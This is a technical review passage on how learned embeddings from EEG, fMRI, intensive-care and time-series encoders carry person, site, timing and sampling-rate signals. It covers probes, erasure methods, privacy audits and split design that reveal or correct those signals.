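In *Reduced latent leakage does not reliably predict lower likelihood bias*, Pan (2026) tested whether a cleaner representation leads to a better final result in particle physics. Pan trained networks on public data from the ATLAS experiment to distinguish the sprays of particles produced by top quarks from more ordinary ones. The networks divided their representation into one part for the physics and another for nuisance variables such as detector conditions. Leakage here means that a probe can read the type of particle from the nuisance part. Training the two parts to stay separate reduced that probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.606, while the main classifier's AUROC remained at 0.952.

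The outcome was the signal strength, the estimated amount of signal divided by the true amount, which should be 1. Pan measured the largest error in this estimate under changes in detector conditions that the statistical analysis had not allowed for. Across 18 trained models, the rank correlation between leakage and error was 0.036. The error did not fall in three of the six comparisons where leakage had fallen substantially.

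Pan then fixed every setting and decision rule in advance and repeated the test on new data, with three random starting points. Leakage fell by 0.32 to 0.34 each time, but the error rose in two runs, from 0.0134 to 0.0224 and from 0.0048 to 0.0146, and fell in the third, from 0.0091 to 0.0055. Less leakage therefore does not guarantee less error, though three runs on one dataset cannot establish how often the error rises. A plausible reason, Pan suggests, is that the probe's score is an average over all events, whereas the estimate can depend on small distortions among the few events with the highest scores.

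## Brain recordings: the person and the site in the embedding

In the EEG test with three references, every patient appeared under every reference, so the researchers could reverse the link between reference and diagnosis. Nobody can do this with a patient's identity, because a person with Alzheimer's disease has no healthy version to record. Whatever makes that person's EEG recognisable therefore always comes with the same diagnosis.

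Splitting the data by patient prevents the cruder problem of a model memorising patients, which Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) examined in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, using digital health data. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* shows how severe this problem can be, using hand-computed frequency features from people with and without major depression. The researchers trained a classifier only to recognise individuals, without giving it their diagnoses. When they looked up the diagnosis of each person it predicted, the results separated patients from controls perfectly. An ordinary depression classifier had an AUROC of 0.9996 when segments from one person could be in both the training and test sets, and 0.939 when they could not.

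### When unseen people are not enough

A head can use the traits that make individuals recognisable even when it is tested on new people. Suppose the patients in a study of 60 people are older than the controls, and age changes the overall shape of the EEG spectrum. A head can learn that shape from 48 people and apply it successfully to the other 12, because both groups have the same age imbalance. It would fail at a hospital where patients and controls were the same age.

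Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) point out in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* that high accuracy on unseen people may come from a real marker of the disease, from stable personal traits that happen to accompany the diagnosis in a given study, or from both.

The same videos can also appear on both sides of the split. Emotion studies often show everyone the same videos and take the emotion label from the video, so a head that recognises the video can predict the label without detecting emotion. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (Xu and Plataniotis, 2026) found that linear probes could identify the video at six to fifteen times the chance rate. Published classifiers already tested on unseen people lost 2 to 44 percentage points when the videos were also new.

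### FMScope: separating the person from the label

Lin and colleagues developed FMScope, a set of five measurements on frozen embeddings, to investigate this ambiguity before anyone retrains an encoder. They applied it to LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, all trained to fill in hidden parts of EEG recordings. They chose four datasets according to whether the label changes within a person and whether earlier research had established an EEG marker for it.

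The accuracies below are for unseen people and weight both classes equally, so guessing scores 50%. The last column shows the accuracy of a linear classifier on hand-computed frequency features.

| Dataset | People | Classes | Label changes within a person | Established marker | Heads on the three encoders | Frequency features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEGMAT | 36 | rest, mental arithmetic | yes | yes | 70.8–75.5% | 84.7% |
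| SleepDep | 36 | rested, 24 hours without sleep | yes | no | 54.2–55.6% | 54.2% |
| ADFTD | 65 | healthy, Alzheimer's | no | yes | 75.1–81.4% | 58.7% |
| Stress | 17 | lower, higher reported stress | for 3 people | no | 44.0–49.7% | 50.6% |

An earlier evaluation had reported 90.5% on the stress data, with the same people in training and test.

The first measurement estimates how much of the variation among embeddings is associated with the person and how much with the label. Each recording yields many five-second windows. For each person, the squared distance between their average embedding and the overall average is multiplied by their number of windows. The sum of these products over all people, divided by the total variation, is the person's share. The same calculation with classes in place of people gives the label's share. The person accounted for 18% to 59% of the variation and the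 label for 0.5% to 6.6%.

Part of that gap arises simply because there are more people than labels. With *S* people and *N* windows, the person's share under pure noise would be about (*S* − 1)/(*N* − 1), or 2% for EEGMAT. The measured shares were 13 to 89 times the noise level, but these multiples also depend on the number of windows. CBraMod's share was about twice as large on ADFTD as on EEGMAT (59% versus 30%), but its multiple was about six times as large (89 versus 14) because ADFTD has far more windows. The noise baseline also treats windows as independent, although windows from one recording share an electrode placement. ADFTD has only one recording per person, so the effect of the person cannot be separated from that of the session.

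Fine-tuning the encoders increased the person's share in all 12 combinations of encoder and dataset, by 10 to 63 percentage points, but increased accuracy on unseen people in only three.

### What linear removal did

The second measurement uses LEACE, the closed-form erasure method, to remove every direction along which people's average embeddings differ. For 36 people, there are at most 35 such directions. The table shows the results for EEGMAT in percentages. Guessing the person at random would score 2.8%.

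| Encoder | Person, linear probe before | Person, linear probe after | Person, nonlinear probe after | Task accuracy before | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 79.6 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 75.5 | +12.0 |
| CBraMod | 70.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 70.8 | +6.0 |
| REVE | 99.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 75.5 | +7.4 |

LaBraM overtook the frequency features, while the other two encoders remained below them. Task accuracy also rose by 4 to 27 points on three further datasets with established markers. On two external datasets without an established marker, it fell in five of six cases, by up to 18 points. Linear erasure did not always remove all information about a person's identity. On SleepDep, a nonlinear probe still identified people from REVE's embeddings after erasure with 56.4% accuracy.

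Everyone in EEGMAT contributed one recording of each class, so identity could not predict the class, and the gains on that dataset are not evidence of a shortcut. Erasing identity helped because large differences between people had obscured the small difference between each person's two recordings. The method may be hard to use in a clinic. The number of erased directions suggests that Lin and colleagues computed them from everyone, including the people held out to test the head. If so, the erasure used recordings of each test person in both states, which a clinic would not have for a new patient.

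When each person's diagnosis is fixed, the method cannot separate the two signals. The difference between the average patient and the average healthy person is a difference between people, so erasing all differences between people also erases the diagnosis. Recording the same people again would not help. A personal shortcut is therefore hardest to exclude in the Alzheimer's data, where the encoders had their clearest advantage over frequency features. Lin and colleagues recommend checking whether the features behind such a result correspond to an independently established physiological marker.

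### Where the personal signal comes from

The third measurement tests one possible source of the personal signal. An EEG spectrum consists of a smooth background, which weakens as frequency rises, and peaks at rhythms such as alpha. FMScope fits the power *P* at frequency *f* as

log<sub>10</sub> *P*(*f*) = *b* − χ log<sub>10</sub> *f* + peaks,

where *b* sets the height of the background and χ its slope. Earlier studies had found that the background is stable within a person and differs between people. Lin and colleagues divided it out of the recordings, left the timing information (phase) unchanged, and computed new embeddings.

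Removing the background lowered the accuracy of person probes by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod. Removing the peaks instead changed it by at most 0.8 points, so the conversion itself did not cause the drop. The background carries only part of the identifying information, since a probe on LaBraM's EEGMAT embeddings still recognised people about 69% of the time without it. REVE's probes lost at most 1.2 points when the background was removed. REVE differs from the other two encoders in at least five aspects of its design, and the study does not show which of them explains the smaller loss.

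Probes at successive layers showed that people become easy to identify within the first two or three blocks of each encoder. For the two datasets where a person's label changes, FMScope also compares the directions in which each person's average embedding moves between the two states. Mental arithmetic moved people's embeddings in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.07 to 0.15 depending on the encoder. For sleep deprivation the similarity was about zero, so there is little reason to expect a head that works for one person to work for another.

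### The site in brain scans

An embedding can also reveal which study a recording came from. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) found that linear probes on five EEG encoders distinguished a Korean dataset from a Western one with an AUROC of 1.000. The datasets differ in equipment, processing and patients, so the result does not show which of these differences the probes used. The encoders scored 0.527 to 0.677 when classifying the Korean recordings as normal, mildly impaired or demented, compared with 0.734 for simple hand-computed features.

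The balance between person and site is different in embeddings of functional MRI (fMRI), which follows brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reports that fMRI embeddings distinguish individuals poorly, and that a version of the encoder BrainLM with six times as many parameters did no better. Information about the site, however, is prominent in the embeddings. In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) examined BrainLM and a second encoder, SwiFT, on collections that include FBIRN (schizophrenia, seven sites) and ABIDE I (autism, 17 sites).

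On FBIRN, probes identified the site with 44% to 57% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. On ABIDE, they reached 61% to 89%, compared with 17% for always naming the largest site. Heads trained to recognise autism from the same embeddings scored 48% to 53%, no better than guessing.

One FBIRN site was far from the rest in both encoders' embeddings. It was the only one with a GE LX scanner. MRI scanners measure an image's spatial frequencies and compute the image from them, and this site also sampled those frequencies along a spiral. Most of the other sites used Siemens scanners and sampled along straight lines. Because the scanner and sampling pattern changed together, the comparison cannot show which one caused the separation.

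Tao and colleagues measured the effects of site and diagnosis with a pseudo-*F* statistic, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them, after adjusting each for the numbers of groups and people. The statistic grows with the number of people, so it is not a pure effect size. With *a* groups and *N* people, the share of the total variation that lies between groups is *F*(*a* − 1) / [*F*(*a* − 1) + *N* − *a*]. I used this formula to calculate the shares in the table, assuming that the tests included all 321 people in FBIRN and all 1,029 in ABIDE. Connectivity means hand-computed correlations between the activity of different brain regions.

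| Data | Features | Site pseudo-*F* | Diagnosis pseudo-*F* | Site share | Diagnosis share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 717.35 | 0.15 | 93% | under 0.1% |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 6.78 | 8.24 | 11% | 2.5% |
| FBIRN | connectivity | 1.74 | 12.52 | 3% | 3.8% |
| ABIDE | BrainLM | 441.64 | 0.38 | 87% | under 0.1% |
| ABIDE | SwiFT | 109.30 | 0.41 | 63% | under 0.1% |
| ABIDE | connectivity | 5.11 | 3.92 | 7% | 0.4% |

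Tao and colleagues describe SwiFT's site and diagnosis effects on FBIRN as comparable, but site accounts for over four times as much variation as diagnosis. The outlying site probably explains why BrainLM's figure is 93% even though a probe was right only about half the time. One distant site can dominate the total variation while the other six sites overlap.

To test whether a head could exploit the site, the researchers took all the healthy people from one site and all the patients from another. Accuracy was 97% to 100%, compared with 60% to 80% for diagnosis within a single site. The heads had probably learned to identify the site, since the same embeddings separated healthy people at one site from healthy people at the other almost as well.

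### What harmonisation achieved

Harmonisation is the usual name in brain imaging for the batch correction that researchers tried on tissue slides. Tao and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard method, to the finished embeddings. In its basic form, ComBat replaces each number *x* from site *s* with

(*x* − α − γ<sub>s</sub>)/δ<sub>s</sub> + α,

where α is the overall average, γ<sub>s</sub> is the site's shift from it and δ<sub>s</sub> is the site's relative spread. It steadies the estimates for small sites by pooling information across the numbers in the embedding. The table shows site accuracy before and after.

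| Data | Encoder | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN | BrainLM | 56.7% → 15.5% | 50.5% → 53.6% |
| FBIRN | SwiFT | 49.5% → 13.4% | 44.3% → 21.7% |
| ABIDE | BrainLM | 70.9% → 18.8% | 60.8% → 67.0% |
| ABIDE | SwiFT | 87.7% → 13.6% | 83.8% → 36.6% |

An auditor using only a linear probe would have concluded that harmonisation had removed the site information. But for BrainLM, the nonlinear probe identified the site slightly better than before harmonisation. ComBat corrects each number separately, so a site can keep its own pattern of correlations between numbers, which a nonlinear probe can detect. Autism remained nearly unpredictable after harmonisation, as expected if the embeddings contained little information about it to begin with.

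A linear model that predicted the strength of slow activity in each brain region from BrainLM's FBIRN embeddings explained 48% of the variation on average before harmonisation and 5% afterwards. Most of what looked like information about brain activity was evidently information about the site, although ComBat can also remove real differences between the people scanned at different sites.

### One release, several tests

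An organisation that shares embeddings instead of recordings may want to certify that the embeddings are safe to release. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) ran several privacy tests on the same embeddings from BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, and found that the tests led to opposite decisions.

- The copying test found no near-duplicates among neighbouring stretches of the original recordings. This is weak reassurance, because it does not try to rebuild a recording from its embedding.
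- The membership test asked whether an attacker could tell which examples had trained a head. The AUROC was 0.50 to 0.70.
- The identity test matched embeddings to people already on file. It was right up to 95% of the time for BIOT with 20 people, but only 20% for LaBraM on sleep recordings from 13. It cannot be run on people who are not on file.
- The attribute test predicted the strength of different frequencies in the recording. Its score is the correlation between predicted and true values, minus the best correlation obtained from random or shuffled embeddings. For unseen people it was 0.28 to 0.45.

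Tai compared the verdicts in eight settings, all with unseen people. The membership and identity tests alone would have approved all eight releases. Identity risk was counted as zero because nobody was on file. The combined rule blocked all eight. It subtracts the larger of the membership and identity risks from the attribute score and blocks the release if the result is positive. For EEGPT, the result was 0.387 − 0.169 = 0.218. The size of the result means little, since worse membership leakage would lower it. Setting a separate limit for each test and blocking the release if any limit is exceeded would be easier to defend.

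Whether the attribute result is harmful depends on who receives the embeddings. A classifier using LaBraM embeddings identified five sleep stages in unseen people with 51% accuracy, averaged equally over the stages, compared with 20% for guessing. A sleep clinic would want the embeddings for this purpose, but the same inference could be an intrusion if an employer made it. This overlap between useful and sensitive information also undermines one of Tai's tests of defences, which trained a sleep classifier with formal privacy protection and found that leakage fell only when accuracy did. The test used the classifier's accuracy as its measure of leakage, so the two were likely to fall together.

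The identity and attribute tests differed more clearly when noise was added to the embeddings. At the highest noise level, identity matching for BIOT fell to 26%, but the attribute score was still 0.345 for people who were also in the training data. An auditor who ran only the identity test would have greatly overestimated how much protection the noise gave.

### One decoder, three encoders

Tai also tested whether a decoder built for one encoder works on another. Tai first trained a linear decoder to predict the frequency attributes from the first encoder's embeddings, then passed the same recordings through the second encoder and fitted a linear map from its embeddings to the first encoder's. For a new person, Tai applied the map to an embedding from the second encoder and then applied the original decoder to the result. Both the decoder and the map were fitted using only people in the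 training set.

The transfer worked in all six directions among the three encoders. Average scores on unseen people ranged from 0.244 to 0.435, and the lowest 95% interval began at 0.08. Although the encoders had different designs and training data, they retained some of the same information in forms that a linear map can connect.

Tai supports this with a theorem. Leaving aside noise and errors in the map, the score *G* must be at least √β − ρ, where β measures, from 0 to 1, how far the two encoders expose the same attributes, and ρ is the correlation obtained from control embeddings. This inequality gives a maximum overlap of (*G* + ρ)², but Tai reads a minimum from the measured scores. The evidence for shared information therefore comes from the transfer, not the theorem.

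The transfer gives an attacker little advantage, because fitting the map requires recordings that have passed through both encoders, and anyone with those recordings could compute the attributes and train a decoder for the second encoder directly. The transfer matters for certification because replacing one encoder with another does not by itself remove a leak, and a failed attribute test on one encoder is a reason to expect leaks from the next. A pass is valid only for the attribute, kind of decoder and group of people tested. The three encoders passed a membership test but still revealed frequency attributes, and Tai's audit did not examine age, diagnosis or the recording device.

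## Intensive-care and sensor data: sampling frequency and gap filling

An EEG amplifier takes readings at fixed intervals, whereas a hospital blood test happens when someone orders it. Staff order more tests for patients who worry them, so the timing of tests carries information about the patient's condition and the hospital's habits.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well this timing predicts survival. They studied 272 types of laboratory test in 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For each patient and type of test, they picked one test at random and predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later. One model used the test result, and another used the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same type. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174 types they compared in this way, which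 is the 68% that Badgeley and colleagues cite. For 233 of the 272 types, having had the test was associated with survival, whatever the result.

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than that of patients tested at 4 pm whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Agniel and colleagues explain that doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Early-morning tests are also more common among inpatients, but this accounts for only part of the association between test time and survival.

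The number of measurements is similarly informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients in the fourth class of a standard physical health scale had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in the first, healthiest class. Such differences can mislead researchers as well as models. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to biology, but later work traced at least part of it to more intensive sampling of the sicker patients.

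### Two tests on pairs of records

*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) introduced two tests that measure how much a dataset reveals about the source and time of each record. Hendel ran them on tables of features, such as hourly vital signs and laboratory values, not on learned embeddings. Two of the seven public datasets cover intensive-care stays, and the others cover hard drives, mortgages, ships, online students and wind turbines. Each stay, drive, loan, ship, student or turbine counts as one unit.

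The identity test pairs one record, for example a patient's readings at hour 10 of a stay, with a later record from the same patient, say from hour 22. It separately pairs the first record with another patient's record from hour 22. A classifier made of gradient-boosted trees receives both records in a pair and the absolute differences between them, and predicts whether they come from the same patient. The two pairs have the same first record and the same times, so the classifier cannot use the hour to tell them apart. No patient appears in both training and test pairs, and the identity test excludes all patients who had the event of interest.

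If the records contain nothing specific to a patient, the two candidates for hour 22 are interchangeable, and the expected AUROC is 0.5. Suppose a test set has two same-patient pairs with scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two different-patient pairs with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The same-patient pair scores higher in three of the four comparisons, so the AUROC is 0.75. Swapping the candidates reverses every comparison and gives 0.25. When both arrangements are equally likely, the average is 0.5. Hendel proves this for any number of pairs and any classifier fitted without the test labels, provided that swapping all the pairs at once leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

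The timing test measures how well one can tell which of two records from the same unit came first. If the records do not change systematically over time, they are interchangeable, and by the same argument the score should be 0.5. A mortgage's fixed interest rate scored exactly 0.500 because it is the same in both records. Mortgage records that included the balance, loan age and remaining term scored 0.834.

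The timing score was 0.718 for intensive-care records taken 6 to 24 hours apart. When Hendel took the later record from a different patient, which removes any information about how one individual changes, the score was still 0.697. Most of the timing information therefore comes from a course that intensive-care stays have in common. Both the timing and identity scores depend heavily on the interval between records, so neither means much unless the interval is reported. From the 3-to-6-hour interval to the 24-to-48-hour interval, the timing score rose from 0.592 to 0.881 and the identity score fell from 0.963 to 0.860.

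### What makes a patient recognisable

Identifying patients using only the number of times staff had measured each variable in the previous six hours gave an AUROC of 0.879. Using only the results of those measurements gave 0.850, and using both gave 0.916.

Gap filling can add to this. Most variables have no reading in most hours, and many models need a number in every cell. Carry-forward imputation repeats the last reading until a new one arrives. If a patient's potassium was 5.1 at hour 8 and nobody measured it again before hour 30, the records for hours 10 and 22 both contain 5.1. A few such matches are nearly enough to identify the patient. Carrying values forward without a time limit raised the identity score from 0.916 to 0.993 but hardly changed the timing score. Filling gaps with an average over all patients left the identity score at 0.914, because the average contains nothing specific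 to the patient's own history.

A high identity score could mean only that the classifier can tell a frail patient from a robust one. Hendel therefore repeated the test, drawing the other patient from the five most similar ones available. Carried-forward records still scored 0.977, but the score fell to 0.790 for records with the gaps left empty and to 0.685 for the counts alone. Much of the information in the counts is evidently about the type of patient and the care such patients get. Some may also be about the hospital, since the counts scored 0.820 when both patients came from the same hospital.

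### The effect on sepsis prediction

Hendel tested whether recognisable patients distort a real task by training classifiers to predict whether sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would begin within 12 hours. The data came from a public collection of 40,336 intensive-care stays. In one version of the experiment, the training data included other, randomly chosen hours from the test patients, while in the other it came only from different patients. Both versions used the same test hours and equal numbers of positive and negative training examples. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

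| How gaps were filled | Identity AUROC | Sepsis AUROC, shared patients | Sepsis AUROC, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last value, no time limit | 0.993 | 0.887 | 0.740 |
| Last value, up to six hours | 0.946 | 0.816 | 0.706 |
| Prediction from other readings and past values | 0.978 | 0.808 | 0.734 |
| Gaps left empty | 0.916 | 0.724 | 0.694 |
| Average over training data | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.693 |

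Unlimited carry-forward looks 0.163 better than leaving the gaps empty when tested on shared patients, but only 0.046 better on new patients. The shared-patient test therefore exaggerates the benefit more than threefold. It can also lead a developer to choose the wrong method, because it makes unlimited carry-forward seem far better than filling gaps by prediction, although the two perform about equally on new patients.

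The likely mechanism is that a classifier recognises the patient and repeats a label from the training data. Several consecutive hours before the onset of sepsis all have a positive label, so if hour 40 of a stay is in the training data and hour 41 is in the test data, the classifier can reuse the label from hour 40.

The exaggeration also appeared in a second collection of 12,000 stays, where the task was to identify patients who died in hospital. Carry-forward led by 0.150 with shared patients and by 0.068 with new ones. This result covers a second outcome, but the two collections are not fully independent because one hospital system supplied data to both.

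### When recognition does not help

A patient may well return to the same monitoring system, and it is then legitimate for the system to use that patient's past data. Hendel tested this case by limiting the training data from each test patient to earlier hours whose 12-hour outcome was already known. With carry-forward, sharing patients in this way changed the AUROC by −0.007 (range −0.014 to 0.001 across repetitions), whereas random sharing in a comparable group had raised it by 0.151. The patients were just as recognisable in both cases, so the inflation came from how the data were split.

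All the earlier hours this control allowed had negative labels, so recognising a patient could not reveal that sepsis was coming. Only 805 of the 1,305 test patients contributed any earlier hours. The result shows that recognisable patients need not inflate a score, but it might differ for a condition that recurs, where some earlier labels would be positive.

Hendel also compared datasets on the simpler task of distinguishing records of units that had an event, such as a failed drive or a ship casualty, from records of units that had none. The last column shows how much the AUROC rose when training included other records from the test units.

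| Records | Identity AUROC | Identity AUROC, similar units | Gain from sharing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, carry-forward | 0.993 | 0.977 | 0.120 |
| Mortgages | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.061 |
| Hard drives | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.045 |
| Ships | 0.955 | 0.923 | 0.019 |
| Intensive care, gaps left empty | 0.916 | 0.790 | 0.017 |
| Student clickstreams | 0.660 | 0.542 | 0.002 |

Students were somewhat recognisable from their clicks, but including the same students in both training and test data made almost no difference. The identity score fell close to chance when a student was compared with a similar one, so the clicks mostly indicate the kind of student rather than the individual.

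The identity score does not predict the size of the gain. Ships were slightly easier to recognise than patients whose values were carried forward for up to six hours (0.955 against 0.946), but having the same patients in the training and test data gave a gain of 0.057, three times the 0.019 for ships. Hendel suggests that few records of a test ship reached the training data, because each ship with a casualty had only a handful of records. A high identity score is a reason to compare the two splits, but an auditor should run any split that the intended use requires even when the score is low.

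### Why a calendar split does not separate units

Developers often train on older records and test on newer ones, but the same unit can appear in both sets because units such as hard drives report day after day. With the split at the 80th percentile of recording times, 95% of the drives and 75% of the mortgages had records on both sides. Sharing units still raised the AUROC by 0.041 for drives and 0.043 for mortgages. Leaving a time gap between the training and test data reduced the gain to 0.019 for drives, which was no longer clearly above zero, and to 0.032 for mortgages.

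Some of this gain may come from the labels. Every record of a drive that eventually failed counted as positive, including records from before the cut. A drive with test records was still running at the cut, so nobody could have known then that it would fail. The training data therefore contained post-event information. If training used only outcomes known at the time, the gain might shrink or vanish, as it did for sepsis.

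### The clock as a predictor

Splitting the data by patient doesn't stop a model from relying on timing, because new patients go through the same hospital routine. When Hendel limited the sepsis data to hours with complete follow-up, the hour of the stay and the measurement counts, without clinical values, predicted sepsis in new patients with an AUROC of 0.761. Adding the clinical values raised this to 0.779. The hour of the stay alone scored 0.728, compared with 0.681 for the clinical values and counts without the hour.

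Staff know the hour and the counts when the prediction is due, so a model that uses them is not using information from the future. Agniel and colleagues argue that such information can improve models if researchers include it explicitly. However, it depends on hospital routine. If a hospital starts taking blood from everyone every four hours, the counts will change even if the patients are no different. A warning based largely on the counts may also give doctors little information beyond the fact that they are already worried. Hendel's comparison with a timing-only model is easy to run, and a developer who claims that vital signs predict sepsis ought to report it.

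Learned encoders can have access to the same information. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on 2.8 million laboratory measurements from 3,905 patients with one of two cancers. It predicts which of 162 complications staff will newly record within two years. A second network fills in every missing value, and the transformer's input does not mark which values were measured, so the transformer cannot identify which tests staff ordered on a given day. The number of measurement days and the time between them are still available to it.

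A model given only the number of measurements and the time they covered reached an average AUROC of 0.649, compared with 0.734 for the full model. Timing alone is thus a fairly good predictor, but this does not show how much the transformer relies on it. Measuring that reliance would require changing the spacing of the measurements while the patient's condition stays the same. Lübberstedt and colleagues treat timing as part of the signal rather than a nuisance to remove, which is reasonable where the routine is stable.

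They also checked whether the model was merely detecting a diagnosis in progress, since doctors order tests when they suspect a disease. Leaving out complications recorded within 90 days of the last measurement lowered the AUROC by up to 0.062, depending on the type of complication, and barely affected the prediction of death. The predictions therefore do not depend only on tests that led directly to the diagnosis, although a doctor can suspect a disease more than 90 days before diagnosing it.

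### Running the tests on embeddings

Hendel's two tests require only a list of numbers, a unit and a time for each record, so an auditor can run them on embeddings from a frozen encoder instead of feature rows. Hendel's published software accepts any table with a unit column and a time column. If the units are tenants, the identity test would measure how recognisable each tenant is.

An encoder usually computes an embedding from a window of readings. If the windows of two embeddings overlap, a classifier could match them by their shared readings alone, much as it matches carried-forward values. The interval between the two records must therefore be longer than the window. An encoder that reads the entire stay up to the present would always fail this condition, so the auditor would have to give it separate stretches of the stay.

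The choice of classifier also matters more with embeddings. Each split in Hendel's trees uses one number, which suits a table with named columns. In an embedding, information about a unit may be spread thinly over hundreds of coordinates, and a linear model or a small neural network might find it more easily. It would be sensible to try several classifiers, choose the best one on separate data, and report its score.

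Rahbar's two controls, the raw input and an untrained encoder, also apply here. The encoder may have memorised the test patients if they were in its training data, so the auditor should use patients the encoder has never seen. The audit also needs many units. With 20 wind turbines, the identity score ranged from 0.747 to 0.948 across random draws, and Hendel did not rely on it.

Whatever the score, the second stage would be to train one head on embeddings that include other records from the test units and another on embeddings that exclude them, as in the sepsis experiment. Only this comparison shows whether recognisable units distort the result.

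### One signal at two sampling rates

Hospital records have irregular gaps, but regular sensors also have a sampling cadence, which time-series encoders tend to handle badly. Many receive only a sequence of numbers, without the time between them. A daily cycle takes 24 steps in hourly data and 96 in quarter-hourly data. Such an encoder cannot distinguish a slow process sampled rarely from a fast process sampled often.

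The way an encoder divides up its input adds to the problem. Chronos, a family of forecasting models from Amazon, uses two common methods. The original Chronos tokenises the series by rescaling each reading and assigning it to one of a fixed set of bins, which the model treats like words in a sentence. It accepts 512 readings, which cover three weeks of hourly data but little more than five days of quarter-hourly data. A later version, Chronos-Bolt, joins 16 consecutive readings into a patch and turns each patch into one vector. A patch covers 16 hours of hourly data but only four hours of quarter-hourly data.

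Patches can also misrepresent a rhythm. Quarter-hourly data has six patches a day, so every day is divided at the same points. Hourly data has one and a half, so successive days start at different points within a patch and the sequence of patches repeats only every two days. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) describe this as aliasing, in which a mismatch between the rhythm and the patch length changes the apparent period.

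In the same study, Yu and colleagues prove that patches with similar frequencies occupy a shared low-dimensional subspace of the embedding space and that, with suitable random weights, patches with different frequencies occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces. Frequency here means cycles per step, so sampling a signal at another rate should move it to a different part of the space. They also compared Chronos-Bolt models with patches of 1 and 16 readings, and the 16-reading model largely failed to predict fast oscillations. That model might therefore follow a rhythm well in finely sampled data but miss it when the same process is sampled less often.

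### What probes and erasure found in Chronos

In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) looked for frequency information inside the smallest Chronos-Bolt model. They gave it pure sine waves with frequencies from 2 to 250 Hz, each made up of 512 readings treated as one second of signal. They then used linear probes to classify the waves as above or below a frequency threshold, in seven tasks that covered wide and narrow bands.

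Besides accuracy, they measured how much a probe shortens a description of the labels. The probe predicts each batch of labels before it learns from them, and encoding a label takes −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gave that label. The saving is 1 − *L*/*L*<sub>0</sub>, where *L* is the total number of bits and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the total when all classes are given equal probability. A saving near 1 means that the probe soon gave almost every correct label a high probability. The saving depends on how easily the probe can learn the information, as well as on whether the information is present.

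In the four blocks of the decoder, the part of the model that produces forecasts, the saving was close to 1 and accuracy was almost perfect. Average accuracy at the output layer was 95.7%. The probes saved nothing with random labels, but this control is weaker than Hewitt and Liang's because it does not appear to give every wave of the same frequency the same random label. Training and test waves could share a frequency and differ only in where they began, so a probe could have learned the roughly 249 frequencies one by one.

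Accuracy collapsed at a few isolated frequencies, including 32, 160 and 224 Hz, which are all multiples of the patch rate (512 samples per second divided by 16 samples per patch, or 32 Hz). At these frequencies a whole number of cycles fits into each patch, so every patch is identical and the model receives the same vector each time. In half-hourly data, the same could happen to a pattern that repeats every eight hours, such as a work shift. Patch length cannot be the full explanation, because accuracy held at 96 Hz, which is a multiple of 32, and collapsed at 112 Hz, which is not.

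To test whether the model uses frequency information, Pagani and colleagues erased the distinction between low and high frequencies with LEACE and let the model continue each wave. The typical error in the continuation's frequency was 137.71 before erasure and at most 140.75 afterwards, and erasing only at the output layer reduced it to 134.25. These small changes are weak evidence about reliance because the unaltered model already performed poorly. It was accurate only up to about 25 Hz and failed entirely above 130 Hz, so its error was already near 145.06, the value the researchers give for a complete loss of frequency information.

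The sampling rate was the same throughout. A 64 Hz wave sampled 512 times a second and a 32 Hz wave sampled 256 times a second produce identical numbers, so no probe could distinguish them. The probes measured the number of cycles per step, which reveals the sampling cadence only if the auditor knows the true rhythm, as with electricity demand, which has a daily cycle.

Other properties of a series depend on cadence in the same way. In *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026) generated series in which each value keeps a fraction φ of the previous value's distance from the average. Linear probes predicted φ accurately from the embeddings of three encoders, and the embeddings moved smoothly as φ increased. Keeping only every second reading changes φ to φ², for example from 0.9 to 0.81. Thinning a series should therefore shift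 its embedding, although Choi and colleagues did not test this.

Real series mix several such patterns. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) trains probes on series with a single pattern, then tests them, without retraining, on series that combine two. This design would suit an audit of cadence.

### An encoder that adjusts to the rate

*FlowState* (Graf, Ortner and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting model that lets the user set its time scale. Its encoder keeps a running state. At each step it multiplies the old state by *e*<sup>*A*Δ</sup> and adds a contribution from the new reading, where *A* is a learned decay rate and Δ is the step size. For quarter-hourly data, the user sets a scale factor that makes Δ a quarter of its hourly value. If an hourly step multiplies part of the state by about 0.82, a quarter-hourly step multiplies it by about 0.95, and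 four such steps multiply it by the same amount as one hourly step. The model scales the readings' contributions to match, so the hourly and quarter-hourly states agree exactly if the signal stays constant within each hour.

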